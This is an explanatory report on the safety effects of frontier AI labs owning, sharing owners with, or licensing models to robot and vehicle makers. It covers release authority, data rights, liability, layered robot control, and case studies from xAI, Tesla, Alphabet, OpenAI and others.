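# Safety Consequences of Combining Frontier AI Labs with Robotics and Vehicle Makers

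## What does it mean to combine an AI lab with a maker of machines?

Some companies that develop the most capable AI models own a maker of cars, robots or other machines, or share an owner with one. Others supply their models under contract to manufacturers they do not control. General-purpose models began with text and images, but engineers now use them to move robot arms, make humanoid robots walk and answer questions inside cars. The commercial arrangement behind a machine can affect its safety because it helps determine who tests a new model, who can withdraw it, who learns from its errors and who pays when someone gets hurt.

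A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. There is no agreed cut-off, but *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a state law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a broad, adaptable model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A machine maker builds cars, robots, aircraft, rockets or satellites. An integrated firm is a company, or a group under one controlling owner, that both develops the model and makes or operates the machines. In arm's-length licensing, a frontier lab supplies its model under contract to a machine maker it does not control.

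Control makes a firm integrated, and SB 53 contains a similar idea. Under the law, a lab's "affiliates" include any company under common control with it, even through intermediaries. Their revenue counts towards the $500 million a year above which a lab takes on the duties of a large developer, so a small lab under common control with a big carmaker would qualify. The law may also treat integration and licensing differently, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A lab that licenses its model to a robot maker plainly does that. A firm that runs its own model on robots in its own factory arguably does not, and would then fall under the law's separate provisions on internal use.

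### From merger to paid access

The closest tie is a full merger, which leaves one company with one management. Under common ownership, the lab and the maker remain separate companies, but the same person or parent company controls both. A minority stake is a looser tie. A shareholder without control may gain a board seat, early information and a reason to want the product to sell, but cannot order or stop a release unless a contract adds that power. In joint development, engineers from both companies fit a model to a particular machine, and neither company needs to buy shares in the other. The loosest tie is paid access, in which the maker's software sends requests to the lab's model through an application programming interface (API) and the maker pays for what it uses.

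Merger and common ownership produce an integrated firm. Joint development and paid access are usually forms of arm's-length licensing. A minority stake is harder to classify, and the classification depends more on the contract than on the size of the stake.

One lab can have several kinds of ties at once. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a family of robot models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. The lab opened the planning model to developers in general but gave the models that produce movement only to early-access partners. Parada also thanked three robot makers as partners. In that release, at least, access to the movement models required a closer tie to the lab.

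### Four features that can come apart

Four features of a deal matter for safety. Ownership determines who can give orders to both companies. Release authority is the power to approve a model version for use on machines that operate among people, and to withdraw it. Data rights determine who may keep what the machines record and train new models on it. Liability determines who must pay for harm. A merger tends to put all four in the same hands, while a contract can divide them in almost any way.

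Google's planning model for robots, Gemini Robotics ER, illustrates the division. A robot company that pays for access stays independent of Google, but the two share release authority because the company decides whether its robots use the model and Google decides which versions are available. According to the model's developer page, *Gemini Robotics ER*, Google shut down version 1.6 on August 31, 2026, about a month after releasing version 2, and told remaining users to switch.

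Google's rights to use data depend instead on whether the customer pays. In its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google promised not to use paying customers' prompts, images or videos to improve its products, and a later version of the terms retained that promise. The 2024 terms gave users of the free service no such protection. Even a paying customer's robot may send Google video of whoever is in the room, so Google requires the customer to get those people's consent first.

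Google also makes the customer responsible for safety, including keeping the robot's surroundings safe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for the current version, bars customers from safety-critical uses, such as healthcare and transportation. These terms bind the customer but not a passer-by whom the robot injures, and a court might divide the blame differently.

These features can also be split between companies within a single car. Tesla's vehicles offer Grok, a chatbot built by the AI company xAI. According to Tesla's *Grok*, a support page for drivers, xAI processes the conversations and they remain anonymous to Tesla. xAI holds the conversations even though Tesla controls the vehicle's software.

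### How a general model moves a machine

Suppose someone tells a humanoid robot, "bring me that box". A reasoning model first uses the view from the robot's cameras to break the task into steps: find the box, walk to it, lift it, carry it back, and hand it over. The model doesn't move the robot directly. Gemini Robotics ER 2, one such model, outputs only text, which can include the position of an object in the image or a call to another program, such as one for navigation. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a similar demonstration, in which the model directed Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot, to fetch a snack on command.

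The reasoning model also has to detect when a step is complete. When Google tested how accurately it could time key events in videos, its average error was 0.96 seconds. That may be adequate for deciding when to start the next step, but it is much too coarse for keeping a walking robot upright, which is one reason for having faster layers underneath.

Each step then goes to a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Many of these models predict a short sequence of movements at once, called an action chunk, so the robot does not have to wait for a new prediction before every motion. In the humanoid system described in *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026), the model predicts chunks 10 times a second. Software blends the chunks where they meet and sends target positions to the next layer 50 times a second.

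Those targets specify where the body should go, but not how hard each motor must work if the box turns out to be heavy. A fast controller works that out from measurements of the robot's joints and balance. *HWAM* (2026) also uses a low-level controller to adapt the planned path to the forces the robot meets. In *RAPID* (2026), the controller has two stages. One sets target angles for all the joints 50 times a second, and the other sets the torque, or turning force, of the motors 1,000 times a second. The torque stage follows an old, simple rule: the further a joint is from its target, the harder the motor pushes it back, with some damping to prevent overshoot. A robot that combined the rates in these two systems would adjust its motors about a hundred times for each new prediction from the vision-language-action model.

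Separate safety functions, such as an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors, limit force and speed or stop the machine, whatever the other layers command. They are different from a model that has learned to be careful. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warned that the same behaviour in the company's earlier models was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A safety-rated function has to meet a stated standard of reliability, and good benchmark results do not establish that it does.

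Under a licence, the two companies usually divide these layers between them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a movement model that runs on the robot, recommends that users add both low-level controllers for balance, force and collision avoidance and safety mechanisms specific to their hardware. That leaves the maker with much of the work of preventing injury.

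| Layer | Its part in "bring me that box" | Typical rate | Usual supplier under a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | Plans the steps and checks progress | Once or more per step | Lab |
| Vision-language-action model | Turns each step into movements | Tens of times a second | Lab, sometimes the maker |
| Fast controller | Keeps balance and drives the motors | 50 to 1,000 times a second | Maker |
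| Safety functions | Limit force and speed, or stop the robot | Always active | Maker |

A single company can also build the whole stack, as the robot maker Figure does for its humanoids. Figure is not an integrated firm in the sense used here, because its models are built for its own robots and are not general-purpose frontier models. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a slow reasoning layer, a middle layer that sets joint targets 200 times a second and a bottom layer that manages balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The bottom layer, a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

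Figure argues for designing the layers together because lifting an object changes a robot's balance and taking a step changes its reach. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a related argument from the developers of LeVERB, another humanoid system, that fixed interfaces between layers confine humanoids to slow, almost static tasks. If that is right, arm's-length licensing has an engineering disadvantage, since a fixed interface is the easiest place for two companies to divide the work. This argument is about performance, though, and a slow robot may well be safer. The division of work is also changing. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's largest movement model can now control an entire humanoid, including the legs, where earlier versions controlled only the upper body.

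### Assistance, automation and chatbots in cars

In a car, the most important distinction is who has to watch the road. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, and no human needs to watch. The usual reference is *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. A person using a driver support feature (Levels 0 to 2) is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals. When an automated feature (Levels 3 to 5) is engaged, the person in the driver's seat is not driving, though at Level 3 they must take over when prompted. A car that centres itself in its lane and keeps its distance from traffic can still be at Level 2, while a local driverless taxi is at Level 4.

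Regulators attach much heavier duties to automated driving systems. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for them. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and must keep monitoring it in use. UN News describes these as the manufacturer's duties, so they would not fall directly on a lab that only licenses a model.

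A chatbot in a car is different from a model that drives it, even when the same lab could supply both. According to Tesla's support page in April 2026, Grok issued no commands to the vehicle. IT之家's *特斯拉公布2026年夏季软件更新* (2026) reported that in July Tesla announced an update that lets Grok make calls, play music, adjust the climate control and open the glovebox. Grok could already set navigation. None of these functions is driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes an automated driving system as performing the "tactical and operational" functions, which means choosing manoeuvres and working the controls. Choosing a destination is separate from these functions.

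The line will be harder to draw if a chatbot can request a manoeuvre. IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能* (2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI confirmed in July 2026 that the company was developing spoken control of its driving software. The article gives "turn left at the stop sign" as an example of an instruction. Tesla had not announced a release date. The system would resemble the layered robot, with a language model interpreting the request and another model moving the machine, so the car could make a wrong turn if the chatbot misunderstood the driver.

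### Changing a machine after its sale

An over-the-air update is new software that a manufacturer sends over a data connection to machines already in use. It can fix a fault without a workshop visit, and it can also add abilities the machine lacked when it was sold. Zastrow (2021), speaking for the carmaker Stellantis, said that manufacturers intended to add functions such as driver assistance to cars already on the road. Such changes create a problem for regulators who approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 156 therefore requires manufacturers to run a system for managing updates, so that a vehicle's software stays within the terms of its approval.

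A model can also change without any update to the machine. If a robot sends requests to a model on a lab's servers, the lab can alter or retire that model, as Google did with version 1.6. The lab can't do this to a model stored on the robot unless the contract or the software allows it. Regulation 156 concerns software on the vehicle, so it applies less clearly to a model that runs elsewhere.

### Four effects on safety

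Few studies directly compare integrated firms with licensing between independent firms, and much of the evidence comes from other industries or from theory. Integration could affect safety in four ways. First, a common owner can put a new model into its machines without negotiating a contract, which could bring both repairs and new faults sooner. Second, testing may improve when one firm can examine the model and the machine together, but that firm has no outside customer with its own reasons to refuse a version that looks unready. Third, a common owner that holds the rights to data from machines in use can train on it directly, whereas a licence may forbid this. Fourth, a fault can be more severe when many machines run the same model, because they can all fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Integrated firms face this risk, as does a lab that licenses one model to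 a dozen manufacturers.

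## Which labs own, share an owner with, or supply machine makers?

As of December 2026, SpaceX and Alphabet are the clearest cases of integrated firms. SpaceX makes rockets and satellites and owns xAI, the lab that develops Grok. Alphabet owns both Google DeepMind and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Tesla's relationship with xAI is harder to classify because Elon Musk is chief executive of both Tesla and SpaceX, but Tesla has its own board and is mostly owned by other shareholders. OpenAI used to supply a robot maker and is now building its own robot.

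### Musk's companies

On January 16, 2026, Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. According to The Deep Dive's *Tesla Doubles Down On xAI With $2B Investment*, Tesla invested on the same market terms as the round's other investors, and the two companies signed a framework agreement building on their existing relationship.

When SpaceX bought all of xAI on February 2, Tesla's right to buy xAI shares became a right to buy SpaceX shares, according to Tesla's amended annual report. Tesla completed the purchase on March 12. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) puts the holding at 18,990,195 shares, less than 1% of SpaceX. A stake that small gives Tesla no power over which versions of Grok xAI releases.

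SpaceX went public in June. It lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, Axios reported in *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). The listing brought in outside shareholders and obliged SpaceX to disclose its dealings with Musk's other companies. Much of the public evidence about Tesla and xAI comes from such disclosures.

Musk confirmed on October 20 that SpaceX and Tesla were discussing a merger, according to Thesis9's *Why Did Tesla and SpaceX Call Off Their Merger?* (2026). Each company had a special committee of independent directors to negotiate. Musk called a merger "a good idea" but said he was "a conflicted party" and could not take part in the discussions, according to Berkowitz's *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms* (2026).

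The talks ended on December 7. Tesla told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the committees had failed to agree on valuation, among other terms, and SpaceX gave "price and other terms" as the reason. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, SpaceX was worth nearly $1.8 trillion and Tesla about $1.6 trillion on the last trading day before the announcement. A share exchange at those prices would have given SpaceX's shareholders about 53% of the combined company. But investors and advisers thought Tesla's shareholders would want a premium of at least 20%, which would have reduced the SpaceX shareholders' stake to about 48%. Tesla's share price had also risen about 19% in two weeks on hopes of a deal, so SpaceX would have paid a premium on a price that the talks had already raised.

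The failure is also evidence that Tesla and xAI are better described as companies under common leadership than as a single integrated firm. Berkowitz writes that Musk controls both, yet independent directors failed to agree on a deal that he openly favoured. Parekh reports that Musk has a majority of SpaceX's votes but only about 20% of Tesla's. Waymo and Google DeepMind, by contrast, have a parent company that can settle disagreements between them. As chief executive of both Tesla and xAI, Musk may still get much of what an owner could order in practice.

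The talks could resume. Berkowitz warns that the announcement may be a negotiating move, and Parekh expects Musk to try again piece by piece, perhaps starting with Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. If SpaceX bought the Optimus business, it would own both a frontier lab and a humanoid robot, while Tesla would keep its car business.

### What still connects Tesla and xAI

Most of the money passing between Tesla and SpaceX pays for batteries. GeekRadar's *Tesla and SpaceX end merger talks after failing to agree on price* (2026) reports that Tesla earned $626 million in the first nine months of 2026 from selling SpaceX its Megapacks, which are large stationary batteries. At the end of September, SpaceX owed Tesla $729 million, including $588 million for batteries that Tesla had not yet delivered. The $626 million and $729 million cannot be added together, because some of the debt may be for batteries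 already counted in the revenue.

In 2025, Tesla recorded only about $4 million in expenses under its agreements with xAI, compared with about $430 million in revenue from the lab, mainly for Megapack batteries. Because the two companies are related, the prices may not reflect what xAI's services are worth. Tesla's audit committee has to approve such deals and considers, among other things, whether an unrelated company would have offered terms at least as good.

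Two joint projects also formally survive the end of the talks. Terafab is a planned chip plant in Texas that would make one kind of chip for Tesla's cars and robots and another for SpaceX's computers in orbit. Macrohard, also called Digital Optimus, is software meant to do office work on a computer. SpaceX said in its May prospectus that both projects were at a very early stage and that it and Tesla had not settled the financial terms or who would own the intellectual property. Intel, a chipmaker, joined Terafab in April, but according to Electrek, neither it nor Tesla was obliged to stay.

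Digital Optimus is the nickname of an office software agent, which does not control the Optimus robot. Teslarati's *What is Digital Optimus?* describes a division of labour much like that of the layered robot in the previous section. Grok does the slow planning, while a faster Tesla model processes the last five seconds of screen activity and operates the keyboard and mouse. Tesla intends to run the software on the chips in its parked cars. If it does, it will have to isolate an agent built partly on another company's model from the driving software on the same hardware. Musk expected a release around September 2026.

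Grok is the tie that drivers can see. It could only talk when Tesla added it to cars in July 2025, as EVXL reported in *Tesla Rolls Out Grok AI Integration in Vehicles with 2025.26 Software Update* (2025). It has since gained control of a few convenience features, though Electrek noted that most premium carmakers already offered this. Tesla has also extended Grok to Britain and the rest of Europe, according to The Independent's *Tesla rolls out Grok AI assistant to UK and Europe*.

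Tesla decides which functions of its cars Grok may operate, and xAI decides which version of the model answers. xAI, rather than Tesla, holds the conversations. How the companies would share the cost of an injury is not public. An injured person would probably seek compensation from Tesla first, because it built the car.

Tesla and xAI are the best-known pairing of a frontier lab with a maker of cars and robots. As of December 2026, passengers can use xAI's Grok in Tesla's cars, but Tesla's own neural networks drive the cars and control the robots.

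### Alphabet

Alphabet controls Waymo, a driverless taxi company, and in robotics it supplies independent companies. Waymo began as a Google project and is now a separate company. It buys cars from manufacturers, including Jaguar, adds its own sensors, computers and driving software, and operates them as taxis.

Alphabet owns both Google DeepMind and Waymo, but carmakers build Waymo's vehicles. Waymo chooses which version of the driving software runs, can withdraw it, and holds the recordings from its fleet. As the operator, it is also the obvious company to sue after a crash, though a carmaker would still be responsible for a faulty brake. Alphabet could let Google DeepMind train on Waymo's recordings without the negotiation that two independent companies would need, although privacy law and Waymo's promises to passengers would still limit what it could share. Having the same parent does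 not mean the two companies use the same model. Waymo's researchers built an experimental driving model called EMMA on Google's Gemini in 2024, but it is far from being the software that carries passengers.

Google DeepMind makes no robots. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* names three companies that work with DeepMind's models: Boston Dynamics, Agile Robots and Apptronik, which makes the Apollo humanoid. More than 100 other testers have access. Google invested in at least one of the three, Apptronik, in a 2025 funding round. It therefore has a financial reason to want Apollo to succeed, but the investment doesn't give it control of the company.

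Google once owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics and now supplies it with models. Google bought the company in 2013 and sold it to the Japanese investor SoftBank in 2017, and the carmaker Hyundai took control in 2021. If a Gemini model misbehaved on a Boston Dynamics robot today, Google could stop offering that version, but Boston Dynamics and its parent, Hyundai, would make the decisions about the robots.

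Under its standard terms, Google does not use paying customers' data to improve its products, but the data terms for these partners may differ. Early-access partners for the movement models can negotiate their own contracts, and a robot maker may have good reason to share its recordings if it wants a better model for its own hardware.

### OpenAI

OpenAI had a robotics team in its early years but wound it down in 2020. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later cited a shortage of robot data and a more efficient route to general AI through other methods. According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), the company built a new team in 2024 and announced a partnership with the humanoid maker Figure to develop models for Figure's robots.

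OpenAI and Figure ended their partnership in February 2025, and Figure announced that it would build the AI for its robots in-house. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, argued that a robot company could outsource neither its AI nor its hardware. OpenAI had invested in Figure in 2024, but its stake did not prevent the split. Figure now uses its own models in its robots, so it controls releases and data without any frontier lab.

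OpenAI decided to build a humanoid itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to demonstrate it in public in 2027. He regards the robot's "brain" as a harder problem than its body, as Parvez reported in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (2026). If he is right, a lab entering robotics already has the scarcer skill, but it still has to learn how to make a machine that is safe to stand next to, which robot makers have practiced for years.

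In November 2026, OpenAI confirmed to Shao that it had dissolved its separate robotics team. The robotics researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff went to a product organisation that reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

OpenAI said the change was meant to speed up its work on robots. At the start of the year, its researchers assumed the best starting point was a video generator such as Sora, because a model that makes realistic video must encode some information about how objects move. They then found they could apply general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, directly to robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably saw robotics as "no longer a special problem".

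Cost may also have contributed. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and Altman had already told staff to give up "side quests". The company dropped Sora partly to free computing power for other products. The two explanations are compatible, because a separate robotics team is easier to cut if general models can do much of its work.

The reorganisation complicates safety because the people who train the model and the people who build the robot now report to different executives, even though they work for the same company. If a general model can run a robot without a specialised version, a new release of that model may also be a new release for robots. OpenAI has no humanoid on sale, so its authority to release one and its liability for it remain hypothetical.

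### Amazon, Nvidia and the Chinese companies

Amazon bought Zoox, a maker of driverless taxis, in 2020. It also trains its own general-purpose models, called Nova, and is a large investor in the AI lab Anthropic. Zoox designs and builds its vehicle, which has no steering wheel, so Amazon's ownership extends further into the hardware than Alphabet's. Owning Zoox doesn't imply that an Amazon language model drives the taxi. Amazon is an integrated firm only if it counts as a frontier lab, and its models have usually trailed the leading ones.

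Nvidia is mainly a supplier. It sells the chips and onboard computers that many robots and cars use, and publishes models that manufacturers can download and adapt, such as GR00T for humanoids and Alpamayo for driving. Nvidia cannot take back a copy that a robot maker has already downloaded and modified, whereas Google can retire a version that runs on its own servers. The maker of a robot that uses a downloaded model therefore has almost all of the release authority, and probably most of the liability, while Nvidia may learn little about how its model behaves in use.

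Several Chinese companies build both models and machines. XPeng makes cars, is developing a humanoid robot, and writes its own driving models. It also supplies technology to Volkswagen, which owns a minority stake in it. XPeng's models are specialised for its machines, so it is closer to Figure or Tesla than to a frontier lab. The phone maker Xiaomi comes closer to being a fully integrated firm, because it makes electric cars and also releases general-purpose language models called MiMo. Baidu, like Alphabet, develops language models (Ernie) and runs a driverless taxi service (Apollo Go) with vehicles that a separate manufacturer builds.

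### Why companies join or stay apart

The reasons companies give for joining are mostly about money and supply. Tesla's executives said the investment in xAI would spare Tesla from spending similar resources on AI, and Musk said it would help manage large fleets of driverless cars and Optimus robots, as Mathews reported in *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Musk also said that "a lot" of investors had asked for the deal, but The Deep Dive reported in its headline that Tesla went ahead after shareholders had said no.

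SpaceX bought xAI because Musk wants to put data centres in orbit, where solar power is plentiful. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. In *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, Condon and O'Brien (2026) also quote Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who doubted that companies would move their computing off the ground. In its prospectus, SpaceX described the purchase as combining its launches and communications network with xAI's AI development. Under Musk's plan, satellites would carry xAI's computers, and Grok would not have to steer anything. This merger, the most complete between a frontier lab and a machine maker, is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a lab's models control machines among people.

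Chips are another motive. Musk told Tesla's investors that without Terafab the company would not have enough AI chips to increase production of Optimus, according to a transcript published by AllMind. In October, he argued that the merger would deepen cooperation on chip design, robotics and software, Rao and Hoffman reported in *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (2026). Tesla had given its committee a wider brief than a merger, to "explore deepening" the relationship, according to ABC News in *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). Dissolving the committee therefore also ended that formal way to pursue looser arrangements.

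Google DeepMind's case for staying separate from robot makers is that it can supply more of them. Carolina Parada, its head of robotics, told reporters that the aim was an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot". A lab that owned one robot maker might struggle to win the trust of that maker's competitors. Licensing to many companies also becomes more practical as models get easier to transfer between robots. The Next Web reports that Google's on-device model can learn to run an unfamiliar robot from fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training.

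A lab that stays separate from robot makers depends on other companies' hardware. The Next Web notes that China makes many of the robots that might run Google's software, and that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds. A lab that builds its own robots has more control over that risk, although it may still need Chinese parts.

Companies say they have joined to save money, secure chips and find cheaper computing, and have stayed apart to reach more customers. None of these stated reasons is about safety, so if one arrangement turns out to be safer, that will probably be a side effect.

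### The arrangements compared

The ownership column below is based mostly on public records. Few of the contracts are public, so many entries for release authority, data rights and liability are inferences from who supplies the model and who sells or operates the machine. The last column gives the company that an injured person would probably pursue first, which may not be the one that ends up paying.

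| Arrangement | Ownership | Release authority | Data rights | Likely first target of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI with SpaceX's rockets and satellites | One company | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Grok in Tesla cars | Separate companies with the same chief executive; Tesla owns under 1% of SpaceX | Tesla for the car's functions, xAI for the model | xAI processes conversations, which stay anonymous to Tesla | Tesla |
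| Google DeepMind and Waymo | Common parent, Alphabet | Waymo for its taxis | Waymo holds them; Alphabet could allow sharing | Waymo, or the carmaker for a vehicle defect |
| Google DeepMind with Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots | No common control | Split between Google and the robot maker | Set by contract | The robot maker |
| OpenAI's planned humanoid | One company | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
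| Figure's humanoids | Independent maker with its own models | Figure | Figure | Figure |
| Amazon and Zoox | Amazon owns Zoox | Zoox, under Amazon | Zoox holds them; Amazon could allow sharing | Zoox |
| Makers that adapt Nvidia's published models | No common control | The maker, once it has a copy | The maker, unless a contract says otherwise | The maker |
| XPeng's and Xiaomi's own machines | One company in each case | The company | The company | The company |
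| Baidu's driverless taxis | One company, using vehicles from a separate manufacturer | Baidu | Baidu | Baidu, or the manufacturer for a vehicle defect |

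## Does common ownership put new models into machines sooner?

Common ownership can save weeks or months when a company first connects a model to its machines. It saves less time on later versions of the model and almost none on building the machines. Too few dates are public to measure the effect, but independent companies have put new models on trial robots about as quickly as related companies have put them in cars.

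### What a common owner can skip

An independent robot maker usually has to agree with a lab on price, permitted uses, rights to recordings, responsibility for injuries, and how much notice the lab gives before changing a version. A common owner can tell engineers to start before the lawyers have settled the accounts. This saves time mostly on the first version, since a signed contract can cover later ones too. For some models it saves almost no time. For example, a developer can accept Google's standard terms for its robot planning model online and start the same day. Google bars safety-critical uses, which would still need a separate agreement.

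A shared product plan may save more time than not having to negotiate a contract. If a robot's designers know which model the lab will finish in six months, they can choose cameras and an onboard computer to suit it. A lab can share its plans with an outside partner, but it risks a leak to competitors. Joint development gives independent companies part of this advantage.

A maker can use over-the-air updates to install a new model on every compatible machine within days. Independent makers also control their own updates, so a common owner adds only the power to make the lab and the maker release on the same date.

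Common ownership also guarantees the lab a customer. This puts the lab's own models into machines sooner but may delay the use of better models from rival labs. An independent maker can switch to a rival's model, while a maker that shares an owner with a lab may have to wait for that lab to catch up.

### What takes just as long under any owner

OpenAI's plan to build a humanoid robot shows how much work remains once a capable model exists. The company listed 27 robotics jobs on September 19, 2026, up from 11 in May, according to *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026), an analysis of the advertisements by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. OpenAI wanted engineers to design gears, motors and the actuators that move a robot's joints. It also wanted test benches to measure the actuators' torque, temperature and endurance. A supply-chain manager would take the robot from prototypes through a first production run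 to high-volume manufacturing, inspecting early parts and finding second suppliers.

Hiring more people cannot speed up some of this work. If a part wears out after a thousand hours, running a hundred gearboxes for a hundred hours each will not reveal the problem. Companies also do not control how long permits take. A regulator that must approve a vehicle without a steering wheel, such as Tesla's Cybercab, needs evidence about the vehicle regardless of who owns the lab.

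A lab that starts without a factory gets a new model into machines sooner by using other companies' robots than by building its own. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was controlling other companies' robots in 2026, while OpenAI hopes to show its own humanoid in 2027.

### The dates so far

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Musk said that week that Tesla would put Grok in its cars, and Tesla soon began sending out the software, as Electrek's *Tesla launches new software update with Grok* reported. All new Teslas came with Grok from July 12, according to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk’s latest blending of business interests*. Hardware still held some owners back. Tesla North's *Tesla 2025.26 Software Update* (2025) reported that Grok was available only in the United States and only in cars with AMD infotainment chips.

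The three-day interval depends on which release the count starts from. xAI released the first version of Grok in November 2023, and Tesla drivers got no version until July 2025, 20 months later. Mercedes-Benz, which had no ownership tie to OpenAI, began a trial of ChatGPT in its American cars in June 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's launch. Tesla did not yet own any xAI shares in July 2025, so the quick installation of Grok is evidence about two companies with the same chief executive, not about common ownership.

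Tesla took three days to install a new Grok model but much longer to let Grok operate anything. Navigation came by spring 2026, and the convenience features, such as control of the glovebox, took a year. Tesla began adding them around July 10, 2026, according to Basenor's *Tesla 2026.26 Summer Update* (2026), a post by a seller of Tesla accessories.

Google DeepMind's robot models reached independent companies at least as promptly. The lab launched the first version of Gemini Robotics in March 2025 in partnership with Apptronik. The encyclopedia article *Gemini Robotics* lists Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools as early testers. Version 1.5 followed in September 2025. Google announced version 2 in July 2026 and published demonstrations on Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid the same day.

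*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version on November 10, only 103 days later. By then the model had worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to the Chinese news report *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), Apollo 2 picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of further training had improved the model markedly and that it lost little performance on the real line. Three companies with no common owner had put a new model to work in a factory before it was announced to the public.

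That was a proof of concept, though, and Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast it worked. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot handling 1,000 brackets a shift would get about 40 wrong.

Alphabet owns both Waymo and DeepMind, so it should be the best test of common ownership, but the dates are hard to use. Waymo's researchers published their experimental EMMA model in October 2024. In December 2025, Waymo wrote that it had used Gemini to train part of the model behind its driving software, but did not say when that part was first used to carry passengers. In February 2026, it announced a driving simulator built on Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates virtual surroundings and was then six months old. A six-month gap for a tool used only in development is little evidence that common ownership guarantees speed.

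| Model | Announced | First known use with machines | Role there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | New Tesla cars, three days later | Conversation only |
| Grok, later versions | Various dates | Tesla cars, by spring 2026 | Setting destinations |
| Grok, later versions | Various dates | Tesla cars, from July 2026 | Calls, music, climate, glovebox |
| Gemini Robotics | March 2025 | Partners' robots, by the announcement | Upper-body movement |
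| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | September 2025 | Selected partners' robots, by the announcement | Upper-body movement |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | July 2026 | Partners' robots, by the announcement | Whole-body movement |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | November 2026 | Mercedes-Benz trial, before the announcement | Sorting car parts |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Waymo's simulator, by February 2026 | Simulation, not driving |

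The table cannot show which arrangement is faster. The date a model was announced is not the date it was finished, and Google's partners had worked with its models before the public dates. Putting a chatbot into a large fleet of cars is also different from getting one humanoid to sort brackets under supervision. A fair comparison would need the same kind of model in the same kind of machine. It would also need dates for the end of training, the first trial and the first unsupervised use, and no company has published all three.

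Reliability probably explains more of the delay on robots than ownership does, because a maker can receive a new model on the first day and still find it too unreliable to sell in a product. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports Google's own tests of Gemini Robotics 2 on an Apollo robot with five-fingered hands. The robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but it succeeded only 36% of the time at screwing one in and 32% of the time at a dustpan task.

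### When the model needs little preparation

A general-purpose model that can control robots without special training would remove much of the advantage of a close tie between a lab and a robot maker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised access for any developer within days of the launch, around the start of September 2026. The launch page's benchmark tables include no robot tasks, but the robot company Galbot had tested Astra on grippers, dexterous hands, mobile robots and humanoids by the end of the month.

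The best results in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) came from pairing Astra with smaller models trained for robots. Astra corrected mistakes about the goal and moved the gripper into a good starting position, and the smaller model did the rest. The pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on a set of gripper tasks and 38.7% on a set of kitchen tasks for a mobile robot. Astra also controlled a humanoid, with ready-made controllers keeping it upright, and beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 tasks.

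The model's slow responses were the worst problem. A 30-second walk took 250 requests to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each. The simulator had to freeze the robot during these requests, for nearly three hours in total, whereas a real robot would have fallen over during the first one.

Other groups found a similar division. *VICTR* (2026) describes a trial in which Astra received camera images and the positions of two robot arms and sent back movements for the hands. It always identified the right objects, even on a robot it had never trained on, but models built for robots were better at the physical work. In tests by RoboCurve, which 虎嗅网 also reported, Astra picked up and placed blocks in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted puzzle pieces in only 2 of 20.

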